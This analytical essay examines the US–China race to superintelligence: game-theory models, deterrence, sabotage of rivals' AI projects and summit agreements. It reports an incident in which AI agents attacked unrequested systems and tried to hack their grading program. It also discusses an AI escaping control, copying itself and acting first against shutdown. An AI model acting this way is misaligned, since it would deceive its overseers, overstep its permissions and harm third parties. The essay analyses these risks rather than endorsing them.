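Tan assumes that each side has given up because he is modelling a race that is already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". He contrasts his model with the one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two states choose whether to race. According to Tan, the report found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being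 first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by another RAND researcher, Root (2026), also found that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The second disagreement is about whether one state can make the world safer by pausing alone. Tan assumes it cannot, because the rival will deploy anyway. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses wins with a safe AI 18 per cent of the time, so a large enough *C* can make pausing its better choice even if its rival is racing.

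Here Tan's assumption seems more realistic. A country that has really stopped developing superintelligence is unlikely to finish before one that has not. If a paused state could never beat a racing one, pausing alone would not help prevent the catastrophe, so the catastrophe would cancel out, as in Tan's model. Safe Harmony would then disappear for evenly matched states. If *C* were above about 2.3, they would always be in Trust, however terrible the catastrophe, and below that they would race.

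A large catastrophe can keep two states in a moratorium, but it does not give either a reason to stop alone. A government deciding whether to stop would need to know whether its rival would stop too, and how quickly it could detect the rival starting again. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could let states "step off the ledge" while both are still far from superintelligence. He expects this to fail near the end, when a state that sees its rival about to build superintelligence might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

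Some advocates of racing deny that trust could help. They describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt that winning would bring dominance, criticise this argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). In the usual version, as they describe it, each side gets 3 if neither races, but a side that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on an online forum, quotes an advocate who says that the winner takes all and "there is no pause button".

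Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the 4 for racing alone, which has to include the chance that the side doing so destroys itself along with everyone else. Suppose winning safely is worth 5, and extinction and defeat are both worth 0. If racing alone is certain to win but carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, it is worth 4.5, and the temptation to race remains. At a 50 per cent risk, it is worth 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back. If extinction is worse than defeat, a smaller risk is enough to remove the temptation.

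### Has the race begun?

Many American officials and executives talk as if it has. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

They find much less public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd if the two countries are racing. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

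There is some evidence on the other side. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used this plan to argue that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. Alibaba's plan doesn't show that the Chinese government has the same goal, though China could also race in secret.

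If the sceptics are right about China, Tan's model does not yet describe the two governments, though it may describe some of the companies. It could come to describe the governments too. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. In a trust dilemma, it is sensible for a state to race if it believes, even wrongly, that its rival is racing, and the rival then has good reason to race as well.

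Tan leaves out the danger that a state losing the AI race will start a war or try to sabotage its rival's AI, as do Roussel and colleagues. Katzke and Futerman count war among the dangers that make the race a trust dilemma. Rendall and colleagues also consider the danger of war a reason not to race, since the United States risked war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

### When fear of conquest favours restraint

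In the first calculation, a state that held back was almost certain to lose. If holding back instead means keeping to an agreement that protects both sides, the fear of subjugation can be a reason to hold back.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that would rely on AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor, which could prove to other countries what the chips were doing. In their model, cooperation has a value of 1. A state that cheats starts a race, which ends either in catastrophe or with one state winning and the other losing. They give losing the same value as catastrophe, 0.

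In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Cheating is then a mistake unless the cheat has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning the race that follows. They think inspectors could detect cheating so quickly that a cheat would be very unlikely to have such good odds.

They admit that equating defeat with catastrophe is probably unrealistic, because "states would likely prefer to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs". Correcting this assumption makes the agreement weaker, because a state that cheats may lose the race it started, and the more bearable it finds defeat, the less that risk will deter it. If living under the rival is worth 0.5, halfway between catastrophe and cooperation, a 61 per cent chance of winning is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

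Enmity has the opposite effect in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where fearing a rival's victory always makes teams less careful. The teams in that model have no agreement to keep, so they can make a rival's victory less likely only by taking fewer safety precautions. A government that dreads conquest has more reason than others to keep an agreement like the one Aarne and Petrie propose, as long as it believes the chips would reveal cheating in time.

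## Does the logic of mutual assured destruction carry over to AI?

Aarne and Petrie's agreement would rely on chips whose activity can be verified. The Cold War superpowers had no such technology, and held back from attacking because each knew the other could destroy it. Some strategists hope threats could also restrain an AI race, but others think the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading.

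### Missiles and data centres

Deterrence can prevent a deliberate nuclear war because someone has to order it, and the threat of retaliation can dissuade them. An AI catastrophe could begin by accident, when engineers switch on a system they wrongly believe is safe. A foreign threat might persuade them to stop building it, but if they carry on, the threat doesn't make the system safer and may make them rush.

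Waiting is also riskier with AI, as in Tan's model, because a rival's mistake can still destroy a state that holds back. That state may also become less able to respond with each month it waits, whereas a president whose submarines are safe at sea loses little by delaying.

Nuclear weapons were easier to understand than AI is. Both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, and by the 1960s each could use satellites to count the other's missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI this way, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could enter a crisis both expecting to win, and one might not know that the other's hackers were already inside its networks.

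Unlike a nuclear warhead, an advanced AI system may act on its own. Threats may not work on a system that has escaped its makers' control. As *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) explains, deterrence requires an opponent that can notice a threat, weigh the costs and change course. Sanctions or even bombs might pose little threat to an AI that could copy itself and secure its own electricity. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible standoff between people and such a system. People who expected to lose control would want to shut it down early, and the system would then have a reason to act first, even if both sides would do better by cooperating.

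AI has no obvious equivalent of the missile submarine, but real missile submarines would still exist. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, includes debate over whether AI would change the nuclear balance. Some analysts fear that it could find submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that let nothing through. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even if they used superintelligence. A missile defence would have to be very good, since one that stopped 95 per cent of 200 warheads would still let ten through.

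So a nuclear-armed state with safe submarines can resist conquest by a rival with better AI, and has little need to start a war to stop that AI. If the rival can already disarm it, starting a war would be hopeless. War makes military sense only when a government thinks its deterrent still works but will soon stop working, and it could easily misjudge when that period has begun.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

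*Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned about "better dead than red" thinking, also proposed a new kind of standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to destroy an enemy that has attacked it, whereas under MAIM it sabotages a rival's AI project before the rival can use it.

A rival that built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate everyone else. If the rival lost control, the AI could kill everyone. A state that fears both outcomes doesn't have to decide which is worse, because successfully sabotaging the rival's project would prevent both.

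The threatened government would first spy on the rival's project to learn how advanced it was and where it was vulnerable. Its agents or hackers could then secretly sabotage the training, so that the finished AI performed worse than its makers expected and they did not know why. If that failed, the government could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or the power station that supplied it. After that it could bomb the data centre, and as a last resort it could threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI.

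Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain this ladder of escalation to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities, where bombing one would kill fewer people. The clearest trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming, and people would supervise very little of the work.

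In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such projects are easy to sabotage. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Data centres have already become targets in war. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though neither of those countries has nuclear weapons.

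### Would sabotage work?

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims: that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, that it would therefore sabotage the American project, and that the United States would then back down to avoid a world war. Even if each claim had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be only 34 per cent.

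In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective and doubt that MAIM meets any of them. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A rival could train its AI underground, spread the work over many sites, or rebuild a bombed data centre. Investigators might not be able to tell who was behind an attack by an AI system.

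Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these objections apply only to retaliation. A state that sabotages a project in advance does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can deter the project's builder even if the builder would never learn who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

They are right about retaliation, but that does not help a government find a hidden project or ensure that an attack on it works. A defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney online agreed that these two problems make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The comparison with Iran is also too favourable to MAIM, because Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

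Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. But an attack that took down the American power grid would be obvious, whereas the automation of AI research could grow from a small part of the work to nearly all of it without any single conspicuous event. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, since AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering.

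There may also be little time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years.

The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a more basic objection. A state that gives in to a threat of sabotage loses its AI project, and a state that ignores the threat and is sabotaged loses about the same, so it may as well keep building and hope to avoid sabotage.

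The earlier formula for deterrence shows how serious this is. Suppose the builder would gain 1 from superintelligence, and sabotage would cost it 0.1 in wasted investment. It should keep building unless the chance of sabotage is above 91 per cent. If the threat were instead a nuclear war that would cost it 99, a 1 per cent chance would be enough to stop it, so the threat could work even if the builder very much doubted it.

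Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even against a builder who will not stop. The builder would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But if the builder carries on, the result is closer to a long, undeclared war than to deterrence.

### A hair trigger

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could get away with striking first, but that MAIM does the opposite, making striking first the policy of both. He and his colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories with near-paranoia. Delaying a strike would also be dangerous, because a builder that reached superintelligence in the meantime might be able to block any attack.

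Even a good intelligence agency would raise many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is about to build superintelligence. Suppose also that the agency would raise the alarm nine times out of ten if this were true, and one time in ten if it were false. An alarm would then be right only 32 per cent of the time, so a government that always attacked on such a warning would be wrong about two times out of three.

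A private company's work could also alarm a foreign government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Hendrycks and Khoja say poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect inspections and agreed warnings to reduce the danger. This is plausible as long as states can still use milder forms of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI*, which argues for deterrence over racing, warns that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. States would then have only missiles left, and a government would have to choose between doing nothing and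 bombing a nuclear power.

### Would a nuclear power risk war over a rival's AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines when a state might attack to stop a rival's progress in AI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also concludes that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AI at or above human level than to prevent a rival's monopoly.

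This differs from the usual picture of MAIM, in which the trailing country attacks the leader. A plausible reason is that a leader with a working system would know what it was worth and might have better weapons, whereas the trailing country would have to start a war over a machine that might never work.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to the low estimate. The United States had a monopoly until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, though Russell wanted it to threaten an attack. American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered attacking them in 1969, but neither country did. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries they bombed had nuclear weapons.

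The Cuban missile crisis, which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent, suggests that a state might still risk nuclear war. Kennedy did so even though McNamara told his colleagues at the start of the crisis that the missiles did not much change the military balance. But Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and he could offer to remove some American ones in return. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, especially if its leaders think superintelligence is science fiction.

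That protection would disappear if the leaders changed their minds. According to the RAND findings quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), preventive attacks are most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages from AI, particularly if they also expect the changes to be fast and the first country to stay ahead. Clark thinks this puts government advisers in a dilemma, because explaining how powerful AI might become could make war more likely, while keeping quiet would leave leaders unprepared.

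Some leaders already talk as if they are convinced. Bessent has said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. If a Chinese minister said the same about America winning, officials in Washington might well hear a threat of war.

A leader could accept some risk of nuclear war without preferring destruction to subjugation. On the scale where freedom is worth 1 and extinction 0, suppose nuclear war is also worth 0. Let *L* be the average loss from leaving the rival's project alone, which is the chance of subjugation times how far the value of life under it falls below 1. If an attack would stop the project with probability *k*, the highest risk of nuclear war the leader could accept is *kL*/(1 − (1 − *k*)*L*). The table gives some examples.

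| Chance of subjugation if nobody stops the project | Value of life under subjugation | Highest acceptable risk if the attack is sure to work | Highest acceptable risk if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 9% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 45% | 29% |

Fear of losing control of AI can matter more than fear of the rival. If the rival's AI also had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the limit of 2 per cent in the first row would rise to 12 per cent. So a leader who thinks foreign rule would be quite bearable might still risk war, mainly to prevent extinction.

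These figures apply only if a successful attack removes the danger for good. If the rival could rebuild in two years, the acceptable risk would be much lower. The figures also leave out the war's effects on countries outside the dispute.

Russia may be a greater danger than China in this respect. It has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and a weak AI industry, so it can do great damage but has little hope of winning the race. Hendrycks and Khoja think that countries in this position might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging or stealing their rivals' best systems. Putin has asked why anyone would need a world without Russia, and the same question would then apply to a world in which Russia still existed but no longer ruled itself.

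### Would the builder believe the threat?

In one way, a threat to bomb a data centre is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Retaliation comes too late to save anyone, which is the source of Kavka's paradox. Bombing a data centre would at least stop the AI inside it, so a government could carry out the threat without being vengeful.

The builder can make threats too. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might therefore prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war.

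The American threat also has a weakness. A nuclear reply would not restore the destroyed data centre, and China could answer with nuclear weapons of its own. Each government might therefore expect the other to give way, and they could end up at war even though both want to avoid it.

A threat to end a superpower's AI programme altogether is much harder to believe. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If China launched such a strike, surviving American submarines could destroy China in return. Its leaders would be exchanging possible subjugation for near-certain destruction. Only leaders who preferred destruction to subjugation would knowingly do that, and the Americans would have good reason to doubt that China's leaders had that preference.

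A smaller attack could still frighten the builder in the way that Schelling described. A missile aimed at one data centre would probably not start a nuclear war, but neither government could be sure that the conflict would stop there. A 2 per cent chance of disaster might make the builder pause. Ten confrontations at that risk, however, would carry an 18 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

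### Reassurance instead of threats

In 2026 several researchers looked for ways to make rivals less afraid and so give them less reason to attack. Patell and Guest want the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. For instance, it could write respect for their sovereignty into the rules for how its AI systems behave.

Rivals may not believe such promises. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would not find them reassuring. Patell and Guest themselves acknowledge that a country with overwhelming power might gain so much by breaking its word that no ordinary penalty would stop it, and that a later president might have different intentions.

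But they think partial reassurance could be enough, because a rival would be uncertain about several things. Suppose Chinese leaders see an even chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, an even chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and an even chance that the United States would then use that advantage to destroy their state. The combined chance of destruction is 12.5 per cent. If American promises halved only the last chance, the combined chance would fall to about 6 per cent, which might be too low to justify a war.

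Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would back up the promise by hiding, dispersing and defending data centres, so that an attack would probably fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient. MAIM, by contrast, requires data centres to stay vulnerable so that sabotage is a useful threat.

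The choice between these policies depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and advance unevenly from one field to another, so that no single moment would justify a war. He thinks Chinese experts mostly see the competition this way too. If he is right, well-protected data centres would make both countries safer. But if an intelligence recursion produced superintelligence within months, the same protection could prevent outsiders from stopping a project whose makers were about to lose control of it.

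## Are extinction and subjugation the only possible outcomes?

A government has less reason to race for superintelligence, or to bomb a rival's data centres, if the loser of the race would still govern itself. People who would accept a high risk of extinction to avoid losing usually assume that the loser would not govern itself. They also tend to assume that winning is safe, that the rival wants to dominate them, and that no agreement would hold.

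### Would the loser be subjugated?

Amodei's September 2026 essay makes a more careful case than Bessent's "no day after tomorrow". He wants AI companies in democracies to slow down, but only as far as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he expects the Chinese projects to run risks of misalignment that American companies are working to prevent. Even if those projects avoided a disaster, he thinks they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-controlled drones.

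Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead would consist of. An American company might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI at work in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A better model doesn't produce drones by itself, because someone still has to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers. But this point also supports Amodei's argument. China already makes most of the world's small drones, so a modest lead in software might be worth more to China than to a country with less industry.

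*Against racing to AGI* also argues that a small lead in AI might not be enough for one country to dominate another. If AI improved through a series of numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. The paper cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity. They think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance.

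The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years after the Second World War but did not dominate the Soviet Union. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The Americans had only about 50 bombs at the time and little desire for another war. A year later the Soviets tested a bomb, sooner than most American officials had expected, partly because spies had given them the design.

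AI has spread faster than the bomb did. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Followers can learn from what the leader has published, train their own models on the answers the leader's model gives customers, or steal the model itself. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level security scale, the highest level of which would keep out a powerful state's best hackers. It puts AI companies at level two or three.

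But a lead of several months could matter more if progress speeds up. Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. If progress were ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years at the old pace. That might be decisive, especially if the leader also improved its security enough to stop theft.

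Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such an explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. This is a good reason not to expect to win, but it hardly makes defeat less frightening, because a country that fell behind would be in more danger from the leader's mistakes, even if the leader's ambitions threatened it less.

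If AI keeps advancing at the pace of recent years, the United States would probably lose money, influence and some military advantage from a Chinese lead of a few months, but Americans would still choose their own government. This is much less certain if AI comes to do most AI research.

### Would the winner be safe?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner power over every other country, rivals have a reason to go to war before anyone finishes it. The officials or executives who controlled it would have the same power over their fellow citizens. Its makers might also fail to control a system capable of defeating a great power. People who expect AI to be less powerful have less reason to fear either winning or losing the race.

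Rendall and colleagues instead divide the dangers of racing into three: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of one's own AI. Winning removes only the first, and even that depends on what winning means. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, and some of the people running them dismissed concerns about safety. If the United States beat China without gaining control over everyone else, an accident in a third country could still harm it.

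Racing also makes safety research less useful. *Against racing to AGI* explains a simple model of this by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Developers are safe as long as their AI is no more capable than the most capable AI they know how to control. Tests can show them that they are about to cross that limit, but this helps only if they can stop. Developers who believe that stopping means defeat may continue anyway. Racing also leaves researchers less time to raise the limit. If AI improves twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

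Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading its work. Nobody was hurt. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet, and says that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

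Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. This is a little unfair, because Amodei says Chinese developers might lose control too. The weaker part of Amodei's argument is his confidence that American companies are preventing such failures. OpenAI is American, and Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Amodei's company, said in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

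However, Amodei does not prefer extinction to Chinese rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He accepts some risk because he thinks careful developers can make it very small.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to account for both sets of doubts by changing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing use. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring dominance, and the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because a race is so dangerous. A state whose rival holds back then gets 3 whether it races or not.

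These changes are not quite enough to make restraint the better choice. If the rival races, a state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it never does worse by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that extinction may be far worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff when both sides race could fall below 0, and a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced, provided that holding back made a catastrophe sufficiently less likely. They leave open what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, but they think such certainty is unrealistic because a state's conduct affects what its rival does.

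### Does China want to dominate?

American politicians often talk as if the answer were obvious. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports on a June event at which the United States was cast as the "superhero". In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that China is racing to build superintelligence, found no evidence of such a race in China's public statements or in what is publicly known about its investments.

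Some Americans who spread the idea sincerely believe it, but Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which want fewer rules. Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States, but the Americans had already begun building hundreds more of their own.

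Amodei has a commercial interest too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help preserve Anthropic's lead. That is a reason to check Amodei's claims about China, though it doesn't make them false.

Chinese officials deny that their country is a threat. China's Foreign Ministry called Amodei's warning "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in the Communist Party-controlled Global Times, highlighted his hope of widening America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". Chinese leaders who read that could reasonably wonder what the Americans would do with such a lead. Bauschard cites a warning that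 if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or the American AI effort while it still could.

When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November, he said the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is weak evidence of his intentions, because a government that planned to dominate the world would say the same. Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download, which is better evidence, since a country seeking a monopoly would normally keep them secret. But giving models away can also be a good strategy for a country that is behind, and China could stop if it took the lead.

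The danger also differs from one people to another. The Chinese government has crushed demands for self-government in Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and it also claims Taiwan. Taiwan's 23 million people could face subjugation if China gained a large military advantage, even if China had no wish to govern anyone else. Americans have much less reason to expect Chinese rule. But a government with no prospect of dominating the world has little reason to plan for it, and its intentions can change if it gets the opportunity.

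These doubts greatly reduce the risk of extinction worth accepting. Suppose that slowing down would give China a 40 per cent chance of winning, and that someone values life under Chinese rule at 0.5 on the earlier scale. If defeat always meant subjugation, this person could accept a risk of extinction of up to 20 per cent to prevent it. But if a Chinese lead has only a 30 per cent chance of being decisive, and China has only a 50 per cent chance of using a decisive lead to rule other countries, the limit falls to 3 per cent. These figures are invented, but anyone who doubts that defeat means subjugation should lower their limit in the same way.

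### What could the rivals do instead?

Rivals who want neither outcome could agree to stop or slow AI development. According to the earlier models, two states might keep a full moratorium if each trusted the other to do so. Amodei prefers a slower pace. Under his September plan, companies would first let outside evaluators work alongside their staff. Democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. In November he also proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

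An agreement between governments that distrust each other would need verification. It would probably need penalties too, because inspectors can show that a state has cheated but can't stop it from benefiting. *Against racing to AGI* suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point and admits there are few concrete proposals for anything stronger.

Limits based on counting chips would also become harder to enforce. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every eight months. If that continued, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 550 of the same chips five years from now. Inspectors could probably find a building that holds 100,000 chips, but 550 would fit in an ordinary office block. An agreement might therefore work for several years but not permanently.

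The rivals could also share a lead instead of competing for one. Rendall and colleagues discuss proposals for a single international project that would do the most advanced research for everyone. Neither side would then have to fear the other winning, though both would have to worry about who ran the project.

Sharing safety research would require much less trust. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. In the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent people from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. This made Soviet weapons safer without making them more powerful. Safety is harder to separate from capability in AI research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better weapon.

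### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

So far, China and the US have mainly agreed to talk. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. They also planned a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

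The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But if every AI system counts as super intelligence, the term is little help in deciding which systems to limit.

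Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's official account of the meeting doesn't mention guardrails. The American government also said that both leaders wanted humans to stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Xi and President Biden made a narrower statement in 2024, about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

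Competition continued alongside the talks. The United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the two sides left their chip disputes unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits could strain the relationship. In November, Amodei both praised the incident hotline and called for the United States to hold firm on export controls.

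Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on what AI it may build, but small agreements can lead to larger ones. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, which did not remove any weapons. Less than two months later they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they had already been negotiating about tests for years, and the crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev more than any AI incident has yet frightened Trump and Xi.

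### Could the cure be a world tyranny?

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, thinks that fear of extinction could itself lead to subjugation. He made this argument in a *New York Times* interview with Ross Douthat in June 2025 and in a series of lectures that autumn. Thiel uses the Christian idea of the Antichrist, an evil ruler who deceives the world before the end of time. He suggests that such a ruler would come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe, because people terrified of nuclear war, climate change or AI would accept a world government that promised "peace and safety", a phrase he takes from St Paul. American atomic scientists used the slogan "One World or None" in 1946, but Thiel thinks a world government could be as bad as extinction.

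His worry makes sense without the theology. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if a future invention made it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation. He concluded that the world might need surveillance good enough to stop almost anyone from using it, and a global authority strong enough to make every state cooperate. He recognised that these powers could lead to tyranny. An AI ban might eventually need something similar. If 550 chips were enough to build a dangerous system, inspectors would have to look inside ordinary offices, and a world body with the power to inspect them everywhere might be impossible to remove.

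But Thiel's argument also applies to racing. A country that won a decisive advantage could rule the world without any treaty, and it could use the danger of other people's AI as its excuse. Douthat asked whether a world tyrant might find Palantir's technology useful, since the company helps governments analyse data about people. Thiel did not think he was helping to build such a regime.

The history of nuclear weapons also suggests that countries can control a dangerous technology without a world government. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous atomic work everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it expected the Americans and their allies to control the authority. Governments that fear subjugation do not readily hand over such power, so both Thiel's tyranny and a strict worldwide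 ban on AI would be hard to create.

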